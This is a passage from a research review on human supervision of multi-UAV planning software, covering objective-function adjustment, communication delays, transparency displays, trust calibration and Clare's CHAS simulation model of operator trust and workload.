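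The evidence is limited. In the mission with changing orders, each operator answered only two questions, so 95% and 70% correspond to 19 and 14 correct answers out of 20. The labelling results in that mission are also less reliable because cancelling an attack relabelled the target, which must have made correct labelling harder for operators with the fixed formula. But the same group also relabelled only 40% of the unknown targets correctly when attacks were allowed throughout, so the flawed launch window is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

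Utilization and operators' ratings of their workload did not differ significantly between the groups. Clare therefore also looked at how quickly operators responded to messages, treating a slow response as a sign of little spare mental capacity. In the mission with changing orders, operators with the fixed formula took 22 seconds to answer a question just under four minutes in, while the other two groups took 9 seconds. A question near the end took 12 seconds with the fixed formula, 10 with one priority and 6 with any combination. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they responded to two requests to create search tasks or to the messages in the other mission.

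The long delay in answering the early question may have little to do with the objective function. The question arrived while the orders still forbade attacks, and only the operators with the fixed objective function had to keep cancelling attacks. Dealing with unwanted launch requests would naturally slow their replies.

Clare counted about 36 statistical tests, for which the usual correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.0014. By his account, the higher self-ratings in the group that could combine priorities remain significant, as does the difference in how often the two adjustable groups changed the formula, but the differences in situation awareness do not. The slow response to the early question also narrowly meets the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0012 calculated from the test statistic Clare reports.

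The firmest result is that operators who could combine priorities thought they had done better. Their missions did not go significantly better, and they were not significantly more satisfied with the planner's proposals (p = 0.254). A control that raises confidence without improving results could make operators less likely to notice a bad plan. However, each participant used only one version, so the difference in self-ratings may partly reflect how different people use the rating scale.

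The adjustable formula also contained different quantities from the fixed one, so a difference between the groups could come from the new quantities, the ability to change their weights, or both. Clare left open whether operators merely chose better settings than the designers had, in which case the designers could adopt those settings permanently. To find out, researchers would have to compare operators who could change the new formula's weights with operators who used the same formula with fixed weights.

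An earlier experiment by Forest and others, described by Clare, shows why a plan score is a poor measure of such changes. Six people planned missions for several UAVs before take-off and were encouraged to maximize the value of the targets and minimize the time. By those two measures, the best plans came from a version that did not let them adjust the formula, but the participants preferred the version that gave them the most control. They explained afterwards that they had also considered other things, such as how much risk they were willing to take. When they could adjust the formula, their plans scored worse partly because they were pursuing these other goals, and without an outcome that includes risk, there is no way to tell whether they were right.

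### Working around the planner

An operator whose goals differ from those in the planner's formula may start to treat the planner as an opponent. In the experiment with fixed prompt intervals, according to Clare, one participant complained that the planner "doesn't have same priorities I do". In the 2010 experiment, another wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things". Fifty-three percent of the participants wanted to assign vehicles to tasks by hand because they disagreed with the planner's choices, and one could not see why tasks went unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle.

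The operators may have been wrong in these complaints, since an aircraft that looks idle may have too little fuel for the task or be the wrong type. Clare notes that the planner accounted for such things when the operators may not have. Some complaints may still point to a real problem with the formula. Three of the 20 people with adjustable formulas thought the planner favoured certain priorities even when they had selected several with equal weights.

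When two goals have equal weights, the one that varies more between plans has more influence on which plan scores higher. Suppose one plan covers 60% of the area and tracks half of the known targets, while another covers 65% and tracks only a quarter. With equal weights, the first plan scores 1.10 and the second 0.90, so the difference in tracking decides the result. An operator who selected both goals may reasonably conclude that the planner is ignoring coverage.

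Entering false information to get the planner to accept a change can work once but cause problems later. For example, if an operator gives a routine search the highest priority just to get it into the plan, the vehicles may put it ahead of urgent tasks for the rest of the mission. The false labels left by cancelled attacks caused similar problems.

### Vehicles that fail

The forced visit to the cove also assumes that A can travel at full speed. If damage has halved its speed, A needs eight seconds and arrives after the boat has gone, but a planner without that information will accept the request. Without the request, the damaged A would still have reached the task at 2 after four seconds, and the total would have been 22.1. With the request, the total is 19.9, a loss of 2.3 points.

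Outdoor flight tests show that planners can cope with such failures if software monitors the vehicles. *Flight testing a heterogeneous multi-UAV system with human supervision* (2012) describes trials in which three quadrotors and one fixed-wing UAV worked together to support a resupply mission by a cargo UAV. The operator entered and changed tasks but did not control individual aircraft, and CBBA divided the approved tasks among them. Thirteen of the 14 trials met the mission's objectives. The system withstood failures common in field testing, mainly because it included tools for monitoring and managing vehicle health.

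With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 66% and almost 100%. The success rate also does not measure how much the health tools contributed, which would require flights without them, or how steady the plans were. At times the assignments and flight paths both kept changing, which the researchers linked to the uncertainties of flying outdoors. This matters when operators change a plan, because the answer to a what-if query may be different a few seconds later, once the position estimates have changed.

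*Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) covers an experiment in which operators changed the objective function, as well as outdoor flights used to study how environmental uncertainty and vehicle failures affect a team that a person and an algorithm schedule together. Changing the objective's weights can make the planner prioritize tracking over searching, but it can't account for a faulty camera on one particular aircraft. The health software must detect that fault, or the operator needs a way to mark the aircraft as unfit for certain tasks.

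Health monitoring can also conflict with what an operator wants. The software may withdraw an aircraft with a minor fault when the operator would accept the risk and keep using it for an urgent search. Overriding the software might be reasonable if the fault only makes the camera image less sharp, but not if the aircraft might come down over a town.

### Slow or broken communication

A plan is out of date by the time it reaches the vehicles, and a slow radio link makes it more so. Suppose the operator's order to visit the cove takes one second to arrive. By then A is at position 1, on its way to the task at 2. It now has to travel five units back to the cove instead of four, so it arrives six seconds after the order was sent. The fleet loses the 3.8 points, and A is still too late for the boat. Each second of delay here makes A arrive two seconds later, because it spends one second flying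 the wrong way and another flying back.

Southern (2010), in *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, simulated OPS-USERS missions with delayed messages and three network layouts, one linking every vehicle to every other and two with fewer links. Testing so many combinations on people would have been impractical, so a computer model of an average operator identified targets, confirmed weapon launches, replanned and handled incoming messages.

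Good communication improved searching only a little, and search results did not keep getting worse as communication deteriorated further. Tracking and destroying hostile targets, however, got worse as communication delays grew, and more so in the networks with fewer connections.

The difference probably comes from the information the vehicles need from one another. A vehicle that receives nothing from the others can still search. At worst it covers ground that another vehicle has already searched, and once each vehicle is working alone, a longer delay can do little further harm. But a vehicle that takes over a moving target needs the target's recent position. If the target moves at ten metres per second, a 30-second-old report may be wrong by 300 metres, and one delayed 30 seconds at each of two relays may be wrong by 600 metres.

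Southern also examined whether the operator could make up for poor communication by replanning more often, and found no evidence of it. This would be expected if the delay is in the messages themselves. An operator who replans every 30 seconds instead of every two minutes makes more recent decisions, but the position data is just as old and the new orders take just as long to arrive.

The use of a simulated operator limits how far these results apply to people. Its missions were statistically indistinguishable from those of the human operators whose data went into the model, but that is a fairly easy test, and the human missions did not include Southern's communication delays. A real operator might notice that the vehicles were slow to respond and change tactics, perhaps by assigning longer tasks or keeping aircraft near important targets. The model could not show whether these changes would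 help.

A lost link can also leave the operator and the vehicles with different plans. If the operator approves the visit to the cove but the message never arrives, the display may show the visit as assigned while A carries on to the task at 2. The operator needs to see which changes the ground station has sent and which the vehicles have confirmed. Otherwise, the operator may think the planner failed to follow the order, and either send it again or force a different task into the plan to compensate.

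### Commands sent before the vehicles settle

An operator can also send a change too soon. In CBBA the vehicles need time to exchange bids, and a new task may reopen assignments they have already settled. For example, adding the visit to the cove makes A give up the task at 2, which it had already won.

If all the vehicles receive one another's bids directly, each exchange of bids settles at least one more task, so ten tasks take at most ten exchanges. If each exchange takes a tenth of a second, the auction ends within a second, and the operator is unlikely to interrupt it. If each exchange takes five seconds, the auction could take 50 seconds, and an operator who approves a new task list every 30 seconds might change the problem before the vehicles agree on a solution. Relays make this worse because a bid takes longer to reach the whole fleet.

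Swarms are more prone to this problem. The robots in a swarm coordinate by following simple rules about their neighbours, and they can take a while to settle into a formation or a common direction. Walker and others reported in 2012 that giving a swarm a command early can produce worse results than waiting.

In a simple hypothetical case, ten robots are gathering at a meeting point, and the last will arrive in 20 seconds. The operator wants all ten at a new site a minute away. If the operator sends the command at once, it reaches only the six robots within radio range, and they set off. The other four arrive at the meeting point and stay there until the operator notices 30 seconds later and resends the command. They reach the site 110 seconds after the first command. If the operator had waited 20 seconds, all ten would have received the command and arrived after 80 seconds. But if six robots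 were enough for the job, sending the command at once would have been better.

The operator therefore has to know how long the vehicles need to agree on assignments and how long the task can wait. A search with a ten-minute window can wait for the auction to finish, but the visit to the cove can't because A has no time to spare. A planner could automatically send urgent changes immediately and hold routine ones until the vehicles agree. This would also reduce churning, but only if operators labelled tasks as urgent sparingly.

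### Explaining the result of a change

When a planner rejects a task or a requested change lowers the score, the operator needs to know why. Clare recommends that OPS-USERS give a reason when it rejects a task, which would help in both cases. For the cove, a useful explanation would be that only A can get there by time 4, and that B would then reach the task at 2, six seconds later than A would have.

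It would be even more useful to show how changing the request could reduce the loss to the original tasks. If the visit could wait until time 8, A could do the task at 2 first and then go to the cove, with no loss to the original tasks. The operator may know that the boat cannot leave before the tide turns, in which case those four seconds do not matter. Only the operator can judge whether keeping the deadline justifies the loss the planner calculates.

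The display should also show a new task's value separately from its effect on the original tasks. A single total would hide that the planner had assigned the visit an arbitrary value. Showing "original tasks: down 3.8" leaves the decision to the operator. Clare cites Marquez, who studied a route-planning aid for the Moon and concluded that users should be able to change the cost formula and see how the solution changes. Operators could then see when two equally weighted goals have very different effects.

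Explanations take time to read, and operators have little time when a fleet replans every 30 seconds. During a mission, they may only be able to use a short reason such as "too far" or "not enough fuel", with the details available on request. An explanation also reflects the planner's errors. If the software has the wrong fuel level for an aircraft, it will give a clear but incorrect reason for rejecting the task.

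### Learning preferences from edits

A planner could also treat an operator's edits as evidence about the weights the operator would choose. Suppose the score is the weight for area times the area covered, plus the weight for tracking times the share of targets tracked. The planner proposes a plan that covers 70% of the area and tracks 50% of the targets, and the operator changes it to one that covers 60% and tracks 70%. If the change reflects a preference, then

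0.6 × *a* + 0.7 × *t* > 0.7 × *a* + 0.5 × *t*

where *a* is the operator's weight for area and *t* the weight for tracking. It follows that *t* is more than half of *a*. If the operator later refuses to give up 15 percentage points of coverage for ten points of tracking, *t* must be less than one and a half times *a*. Each edit narrows the range, and the operator never has to set a number.

Not every edit reflects a preference. The operator sent A to the cove because of a report about one boat. Software that treated this as a general preference for coves would keep sending vehicles to them after the boat had gone, losing several points each time. An operator who keeps moving searches away from one part of the map may dislike that area, or may suspect that the nearest aircraft has a faulty camera. The plan looks the same in both cases. The planner could prompt the operator to choose between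 "new information", "different priority" and "vehicle problem", but this would add a click to every edit.

Accepted plans are even weaker evidence of what the operator prefers. An operator who approves a proposal after ten seconds may have preferred it to the alternatives, but one who approves it in half a second probably hasn't looked at it. If learning software counted both as agreement, it would assign more confidence to its weights when the operator was too busy to correct them.

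Preferences may also change faster than software can learn them. In Clare's experiment, operators who could select only one priority changed the formula about every 42 seconds, and those who could combine priorities changed it about every 97 seconds. In one mission, the orders changed every five minutes. A planner that gave old edits as much weight as new ones would still be prioritizing searches when the orders called for attacks. A planner that considered only the last few edits would have little to learn from and might reshape the whole plan after a single unusual request.

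Learning is therefore better suited to stable preferences, such as how wide a margin an operator likes to keep around a storm, than to goals that change with the orders. The operator can enter those goals directly. The planner could also display what it has inferred and request confirmation before using it. For example, after several edits that favor tracking, it could propose raising the weight for tracking. The operator could then accept the new weight or explain that the edits concerned a particular boat.

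Automatic fault detection, such as the progress check that Cline and colleagues built into their planner, can take some of this burden off the operator. In the damaged-vehicle example, it could reveal that A was too slow to reach the cove in time. It would not help with the boat, because A's progress does not show whether the boat is there.

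## Displays of plan quality and their effect on trust

An operator who knows why each task was rejected may still trust the planner too much or too little, because trust also depends on what the display shows about the whole plan. A display can show the plan's score under the planner's own formula, how the plan compares with alternatives, or how closely earlier predictions matched what the vehicles did. Each of these can change an operator's trust, and each can miss errors that another would reveal.

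### A high score for the wrong goal

Suppose the planner awards one point for each percent of the area searched and five points for each target tracked. Headquarters has just ordered the operator to track all four targets on the map, which makes each one worth 20 points to the mission, but nobody has changed the planner's formula.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched | 80% | 60% |
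| Targets tracked | 1 | 4 |
| Plan score | 85 | 80 |
| Value to the mission under the new orders | 100 | 140 |

If the display shows only the plan scores, plan A looks 6% better. The operator accepts it, the vehicles search 80% of the area and track one target, and the score reaches 85 as predicted. After a few plans like this, the operator has good evidence that the planner predicts scores reliably and may trust it more, even though each plan served the mission worse than the alternative.

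To notice the error, the operator would have to see area and tracking separately for both plans and remember the new orders. A record of past predictions would not expose the error, because the predictions were right, and a ranking by total score would also put A first.

A record of predictions can show that the planner was too optimistic, which a comparison of plans made beforehand cannot. For example, if the operator chose B and the vehicles then lost three of the four targets because the targets hid, the comparison would still have looked fine when the operator made the choice.

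### Telling calibrated trust from high trust

A questionnaire can show that a display raised operators' trust, but not whether the planner was reliable enough to justify it. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*, describes trust calibration in terms of behaviour, with the operator relying on the software when it is correct and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. Experimenters therefore need to know which plans were good, and to count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.

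The following example shows why one figure is not enough. The planner proposes eight plans, of which five are right and three are wrong.

| Operator | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 60% of plans, good or bad | 60% | 40% | 52.5% |
| Accepts 80% of plans, good or bad | 80% | 20% | 57.5% |
| Accepts every plan | 100% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Judges four plans in five correctly | 80% | 80% | 80% |

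The first three operators cannot tell good plans from bad ones and differ only in how readily they accept them. The most trusting of the three makes the most correct decisions because most of the plans are right. A display that only made people more willing to accept plans would therefore seem to improve their decisions.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of assistants that use large language models to plan everyday tasks, has the same difficulty with its measure of calibrated trust. Users answered yes or no to whether they trusted a plan, and experts rated the plan's quality from one to five. A user's answer counted as calibrated if the user trusted a plan rated five or distrusted one rated lower. If most plans deserved a five, a user who trusted every plan would score well. The cut-off is also strict, since trusting a plan rated four counts as a mistake. The study kept this measure separate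 from its trust questionnaire, so a general rise in trust could not be mistaken for better judgement.

Acceptance alone is a poor substitute for either measure. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2007) found evidence of automation bias, a tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, among operators whose software used management by exception. Operators can only veto under this arrangement, so those who stay silent may agree with the software or may not have had time to look.

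Satisfaction can also be a misleading measure of trust. In Clare's 60 missions, the operators with the best area coverage rated the planner's proposals lower than the others did, so a designer relying on satisfaction would have seen these operators as a problem to fix.

### A schedule aid that made performance worse

Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee (2007), in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, tested displays meant to help one person supervise four UAVs attacking air defences. Each target had a scheduled attack time, and the operator had to start the arming and firing sequences. If an aircraft was running late, or two aircraft would need attention at once, the operator could request a delay. A request made 15 minutes before the deadline was almost certain to be granted, but the chance fell to zero as the deadline approached.

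One group used a colour-coded timeline of the next 15 minutes. Another group's timeline also highlighted periods when two or more aircraft would need the operator, by muting the colours of everything else, and recommended which attack to postpone. Every participant flew one mission with seven events that called for replanning and another with 13.

The two groups did about equally well with seven events. With 13 events, the group that received recommendations performed significantly worse (p = 0.027). Only 12 people took part, and the experiment also tested other levels of automation, so each of these groups had at most six members and probably fewer. The result suggests that this kind of aid can harm performance, but the sample is too small to estimate by how much.

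The recommendations dealt with one conflict at a time and could create another. Suppose two aircraft need the operator at minute 4 and a third at minute 7. Postponing one of the first two by three minutes resolves the first conflict but causes a new one with the third aircraft. The postponed aircraft also reaches its remaining targets later. The display showed the original conflict clearly but gave no warning of these consequences.

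Operators in this group requested more delays, and often kept asking until they got one. Many of the conflicts were far enough in the future that they might never have happened, while other aircraft needed attention immediately. The highlighting also drew attention away from late arrivals, which mattered more because they meant missed targets, while a conflict meant only that the operator would be busy.

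The researchers reported performance, situation awareness and requests for delays, but no measure of trust. Operators may have pursued the highlighted conflicts because they trusted the software, or because the conflicts stood out most on the screen. Observers tended to rate situation awareness higher with the plain timeline, but the difference was not significant. They took missed targets and completed replans into account, so their ratings partly measured performance again.

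### Less information, better decisions

For a second experiment, with 15 people, the researchers replaced the highlighting with a dashed outline and added a shape to each aircraft's timeline. A plain grey rectangle meant no problems. Triangles grew from its left side for late arrivals and from its right side for conflicts. Their position showed the priority of the affected targets, and their height showed the number of those targets. An operator considering a delay could tick a box next to a target, and yellow triangles would show the problems likely to result.

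One group saw the effects of a delay only on the aircraft concerned, a second saw the effects on all four aircraft, and a third had the timeline without the shapes. The group with the single-aircraft display performed significantly better than the other two (p = 0.004), whose results did not differ significantly. It also had the highest ratings for situation awareness, and those ratings did not drop significantly when replanning increased.

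The four-aircraft display contained more relevant information, but operators had to look at several shapes to judge one decision. They toggled a tick box about 18 times on average, apparently to work out what had changed, while the single-aircraft group did so about nine times. Perhaps five people used each display, so the size of the single-aircraft display's advantage is uncertain. That display would also be risky for missions in which delaying one aircraft often holds up the others, because it would hide those effects.

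Operators who requested fewer delays scored higher (a correlation of −0.55), as did those who fixed more late arrivals (0.55). Each measure accounts for about 30% of the variation in scores. More able operators may have recognized which problem mattered, but a display could help everyone do so. The researchers suggested removing conflicts from the display's shapes, or having software search for them and alert the operator only to serious ones.

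This experiment did not report trust either. A better display may have improved performance by making problems easier to understand, without changing how operators felt about the software.

### Comparing several plans

Both experiments concerned changes to an existing schedule. When a planner offers several complete plans, the operator also has to decide how many to look at.

In one study, twelve employees at a US Air Force base chose plans using a chart with one axis each for quality, time, fuel and the risk of detection. Each plan appeared as a line crossing all four axes, so a fast plan that used a lot of fuel looked different from a slow, economical one. Each task had eight possible plans, and the chart showed the software's top choice, its top four or all eight. Participants had 30 seconds to choose and could look up the figures for any plan.

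Participants had learned in training that one version of the software considered all four quantities and the other ignored detection. With the version that ignored detection, they scored lower when the chart showed one plan than when it showed four. Participants also took longest when the chart showed one plan, because they kept looking up the missing figures, and they were about three seconds faster with four plans than with eight. With the more thorough version, however, seeing all eight plans led them to choose ones that resulted in more detections.

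This experiment measured trust directly. Participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions of the software, although one version ignored a quarter of the problem. But their choices matched the recommendation most often when the chart showed only the top plan from the more thorough version. Across all conditions, about 35% of choices matched the recommendation, compared with the 12.5% expected from choosing at random among eight plans.

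Choosing the recommended plan does not prove that a participant relied on the advice. A person who worked out the best plan alone would often agree with good software, and participants may also have taken the recommended plan because the 30 seconds were running out. Several said they did not trust either version. Showing more plans let participants check the recommendation but did not explain it, and many wanted to know how much weight the software gave to each quantity.

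Some planners produce far more than eight candidates. A planner that tries to minimize time, cost and risk together usually finds many plans, none of which is best on all three. *Extending QGroundControl for automated mission planning of UAVs* (Ramirez-Atencia and Camacho, 2024) describes software that ranks these plans by the operator's stored preferences and removes those that are too similar. The operator rates the importance of each quantity on a five-step scale from very low to very high.

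Removing similar plans is useful because three versions of one plan at the top of a list could look like three separate reasons to choose it. But their filter might also remove plans that differ in important ways. It gives most weight to which vehicle does which task and least to the flight profile, such as top speed or minimum fuel consumption. Two plans that send the same aircraft to a cove at different speeds might therefore count as duplicates, even if only the faster one would arrive before a boat left. The ranking has the same weakness as a plan score, because a stored preference for searching would still favour plan A in the earlier example after the orders had changed.

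### Showing the planner's reasons

Researchers call a system transparent if operators can understand what it intends to do, why, and what it expects to happen. A widely used model, which Bhaskara traces to Chen and others, divides this information into three levels. The first covers the current state and proposed actions, the second the reasons for them, and the third the predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

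Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested displays based on this model. Participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles, and the software recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

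According to Bhaskara, the simplest display showed only the plan. The second added the reasons for it, in a text box and in a wheel whose wedges varied in size and colour to represent factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed uncertainty by making wedges and vehicle icons partly transparent and adding notes, for example that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain.

Participants accepted about 76% of the correct recommendations with the simplest display, 87% when the display also showed reasons, and 89% when it showed both reasons and uncertainty. Each participant saw five correct recommendations per display, so adding reasons led to roughly one more acceptance for every two people. Adding uncertainty led to one more for every ten people, and that difference was not significant.

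Giving reasons could also help people reject wrong plans. If the software lists speed, coverage and visibility as its reasons, an operator who has just read about a change in the commander's intent can see that the software did not account for it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which correct acceptances and correct rejections both rose with transparency. This is good evidence of better calibration, because greater willingness to accept plans would have raised correct acceptances but lowered correct rejections. In a similar experiment, the percentage of correct responses to proposed plans also rose.

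Mercado and colleagues, who also measured trust directly, report that performance and trust both increased with transparency, while workload and response time did not. However, correct acceptances improved when the display added reasons, while trust ratings rose only when it added uncertainty. Showing uncertainty may also have helped people reject wrong plans, which the rate of correct acceptances does not measure. If it did not, it increased people's trust in the software without helping them use it better.

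Other experiments disagree about which information raises trust. Bhaskara reports that Selkowitz and others found the opposite pattern, in which trust was higher when the display showed reasons but rose no further when it also showed uncertainty. Participants in that experiment monitored a robot and did not choose between plans, so they had less chance to learn whether its advice was good. Findings on usability also conflict. Usability ratings rose with reasons and uncertainty in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, but uncertainty lowered them in one by Stowers and others.

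Stowers and others also had people choose between two plans for a team of vehicles. Participants correctly accepted a plan most often with the fullest display, but Bhaskara notes that the study gave no statistics to show whether the difference was significant. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) examined both trust calibration and performance in a base-defence task, which is more informative than measuring acceptances alone.

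Adding a detail to a recommendation can do harm. In an experiment by Wright and others, software advised people guiding a convoy to change their route for reasons such as dense fog. One version also showed that the fog report was an hour old. The report's age is relevant, but an operator who does not know how quickly fog clears cannot tell what to do about it. Wright and others found that this ambiguity encouraged complacency and led to poorer calibration. Bhaskara counts this among the experiments in which more information worsened performance, although the combined rate of correct acceptances and rejections did not differ between the two versions.

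### Confidence and uncertainty

A planner could instead display its confidence as a number. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this in a task where people chose the best unmanned vehicle for a mission, using advice that was right 75% of the time. Only some participants saw the software's confidence, but all participants used both a simple and a more transparent display. Transparency made people's decisions more accurate, but confidence information did not.

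Accurate confidence figures might not help operators choose between plans. Suppose the software displays 90% confidence for half of its recommendations and 60% for the other half, and is right exactly that often. If there are only two plans, the recommended one is more likely to be right in both cases. An operator with no other information should therefore accept every recommendation, and will be right 75% of the time, the same as without the figures.

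A confidence figure is useful if it helps the operator decide which recommendations to check. Suppose half the recommendations are 90% likely to be correct and the other half are 60% likely. An operator who has time to check half of them, always finds the right answer when checking, and accepts the rest will make 87.5% of decisions correctly by checking at random, and 95% by checking only those with 60% confidence. The operator needs enough information to do the checking, so a confidence figure may work best alongside the reasons for a plan.

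Confidence figures must also cover the relevant uncertainties. A planner may report 90% confidence that aircraft will search 80% of an area, even though the orders now require them to track targets. In OPS-USERS, a confidence figure would also leave out the chance of engine failure unless designers added it.

The appropriate level of trust depends on how reliable the software is. A trust rating of four out of five might suit advice that is right 90% of the time, but would be too high for advice that is right only 60% of the time. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes an experiment that varied reliability and transparency between groups. It measured perceived trust separately from the accuracy of people's decisions, so readers can distinguish higher trust from better use of the advice. The researchers left out the simplest kind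 of display because it had consistently produced poor results.

Operators could also choose how much to see, an option that *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) investigated. In its first experiment, 73 students chose between two unmanned vehicles in each of 150 missions. The researchers based the sample size on their earlier studies, in which greater transparency had improved accuracy by about 0.43 standard deviations. If the improvement is normally distributed across people, an effect of that size means about two in three people use the advice more accurately with the fuller display.

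With 73 participants, the researchers had a 95% chance of detecting an effect of this size. An experiment in which 12 people each used both displays would have only about a one in four chance. Small samples may therefore explain some of the disagreement in this field, and a small experiment that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that two displays work equally well. However, the larger experiments asked participants to choose between two vehicles in separate missions, which is much simpler than managing a schedule that keeps changing.

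### Checking predictions against results

Operators can also judge a planner by whether its plans turn out as expected. *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status* (Behymer, Ruff and colleagues, 2015) compared a bar chart and a pie chart for showing how far a mission had departed from its plan. Each chart combined quantities with different units, ranges and priorities. The twelve participants found information about the state and priority of these quantities faster with the bar chart, and preferred it. These results show that people could read the bar chart easily, but they don't measure trust.

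A readable record can still mislead if it is short. If a planner's predictions come true 75% of the time, there is about a one in four chance that at least nine of its first ten will. An operator who saw that record might reasonably conclude that the planner was right at least 90% of the time, and then check its plans too little.

Frequent replanning makes it harder to collect enough results to judge the planner's forecasts. If the operator approves a new plan every 30 seconds, a five-minute forecast of targets found is out of date long before anybody can check it. The display could track shorter-term forecasts, such as when an aircraft will reach its next task, but accurate arrival times do not show that the planner chose the right tasks.

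The operator's own changes also affect the planner's record. If the operator overrides the planner to add a visit to a cove and the vehicles then track fewer targets than the original plan predicted, the shortfall does not show that the planner was wrong. The display should compare the result with the plan the operator approved and note any later changes. Otherwise, operators who intervene often may come to distrust the planner for missing predictions that their own decisions made impossible to meet.

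## A simulation model of trust, workload and replanning

An operator's trust affects how often they intervene, the interventions affect how the mission goes, and the results affect the operator's trust. A single rating at the end of a mission can't show how these influence one another from minute to minute. Clare built a simulation model, Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling (CHAS), to track these influences throughout a mission. He hoped designers could use it to try out changes to the software or to operators' training without recruiting people for every test.

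CHAS is a system dynamics model, which represents a system as stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that builds up or drains away, such as the number of map cells that vehicles have searched, and a flow is the rate at which a stock changes. Flows can depend on stocks, so a change in one variable can feed back to that variable through a loop. A balancing loop counteracts the change, while a reinforcing loop amplifies it. In *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations*, a review for Australia's Department of Defence, Wang and Kosowski (2019) distinguish the two by counting the links in a loop where a rise in one variable lowers the next. The loop is reinforcing if the number is even and balancing if it is odd.

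### From perceived performance to search tasks

The simulated operator judges the planner by how fast the vehicles cover new ground, in cells per second, and notices changes late. CHAS models this delay by smoothing the coverage rate. In simple smoothing, the perceived rate closes a fixed fraction of its gap with the true rate in each time step. CHAS smooths three times in succession, so the perceived rate hardly changes at first. With a 60-second delay, the operator would perceive about 4% of a sudden drop in the coverage rate after 15 seconds and 58% after a minute. Clare treats a short delay as a sign that the operator divides attention well.

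The operator also expects a certain coverage rate. The expectation starts at a level that depends on training and experience, then drifts towards the perceived rate:

change in expected rate per second = (perceived rate − expected rate) ÷ adjustment time

The difference between the two, as a share of the expected rate, is the performance gap:

gap = (expected rate − perceived rate) ÷ expected rate

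A positive gap means that the vehicles are doing worse than the operator expected. As the gap grows, the operator's view of the planner's capability falls along an S-shaped curve. In the standard logistic form, the curve is

perceived capability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*s* × (gap − *m*)))

where *m* is the gap at which perceived capability is 50% and *s* sets the steepness. With *m* at 15% and *s* at 20, for example, capability is 95% when the vehicles do exactly as well as expected, 27% at a gap of 20% and 5% at a gap of 30%.

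Trust follows perceived capability with a delay of its own:

change in trust per second = (perceived capability − trust) ÷ trust change time

Suppose an operator expects three cells per second but perceives 2.4, a gap of 20%. If trust starts at 70%, the trust change time is five minutes and the gap stays the same, trust falls to 62% after one minute and 43% after five.

Clare adapted this step from Gao and Lee's 2006 model, in which trust starts at an initial level and moves with some inertia towards the perceived capability of the automation. In that model, whether the operator switched to manual control depended on whether trust exceeded self-confidence. OPS-USERS has no manual mode, so Clare left out self-confidence and had trust determine how often the operator intervenes. Clare also reports that a larger trust time constant makes trust change faster in Gao and Lee's model but more slowly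 in CHAS.

As trust falls, the number of search tasks the operator creates every two minutes rises along another S-shaped curve:

search tasks = minimum + (maximum − minimum) ÷ (1 + exp(*k* × (trust − midpoint)))

Here *k* is the steepness and the midpoint is the trust level at which the number is halfway between its limits. Replans follow in a fixed ratio:

replans = search tasks × replans per search task

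### What search tasks add to coverage

CHAS divides the speed of the search into the planner's part and the operator's part. Clare estimated the planner's part at 2.9 cells per second from the 20-minute run with an obedient operator. With *h* for the operator's contribution, also in cells per second, the vehicles cover new ground at the rate

new cells per second = (2.9 + *h*) × unsearched cells ÷ 4,150

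The last factor slows the search as the vehicles run out of new cells among the 4,150 on the map. If *h* stays constant, the share of the area covered after *t* seconds is

coverage = 1 − exp(−(2.9 + *h*) × *t* ÷ 4,150)

Clare fitted the total search speed to the average coverage curves from the 60 earlier missions and subtracted 2.9 to obtain *h*.

| | Search tasks per two minutes | *h* | Coverage after 20 minutes by the formula | Observed coverage |
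|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient run | 0 | 0 | 57% | 56.2% |
| All 60 missions | 2.90 | 0.7 | 65% | 61.7% |
| Best 11 missions | 4.42 | 2.0 | 76% | 76.6% |

In the best missions, operators contributed more than two thirds as much as the planner did. In the 26 missions with the lowest coverage, operators created 2.38 search tasks every two minutes and *h* was −0.5, which gives coverage of 50%. Clare concludes that these operators made the search worse than it would have been without guidance.

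The average contribution of 0.7 may be too high. Coverage of 61.7% after 20 minutes requires a contribution of only about 0.4. The two figures differ because the real vehicles covered ground faster than the fitted curve early in the mission and more slowly later. One likely reason is that vehicles have no targets to track at the start and spend more time tracking as they find them, but CHAS gives the planner the same search speed throughout.

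The negative figure for the worst missions is also uncertain, because it depends on the single obedient run and because Clare selected these missions for their low coverage. If an obedient operator usually covered 50% of the area instead of 56.2%, the operators in these missions would have contributed nothing rather than reduced coverage.

Clare related search tasks to *h* with a third S-shaped curve, which rises from −1 to 2 cells per second. It crosses zero at about 2.5 search tasks every two minutes, so in CHAS an operator who creates fewer than that slows the search. But the obedient operator, whose contribution is zero by definition, created none. On Clare's curve, an operator who creates no search tasks contributes between −1 and −0.5, which would give coverage of 42% to 50% instead of the 56.2% in the obedient run. Something other than a shortage of search tasks, such as putting them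 in poor places, must have slowed the search in the worst missions.

The curve has four adjustable values (two limits, a midpoint and a steepness), but Clare fitted it to only three points: the worst missions, the best missions and all missions together. The third point includes the other two groups, so the data hardly test the curve's shape. The curve's upper limit equals the average contribution in the best missions, so no simulated operator can cover more than 76% of the area in 20 minutes. The best mission in Clare's later experiment covered 85%, which would require a contribution of about 3.7.

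### How workload limits the contribution

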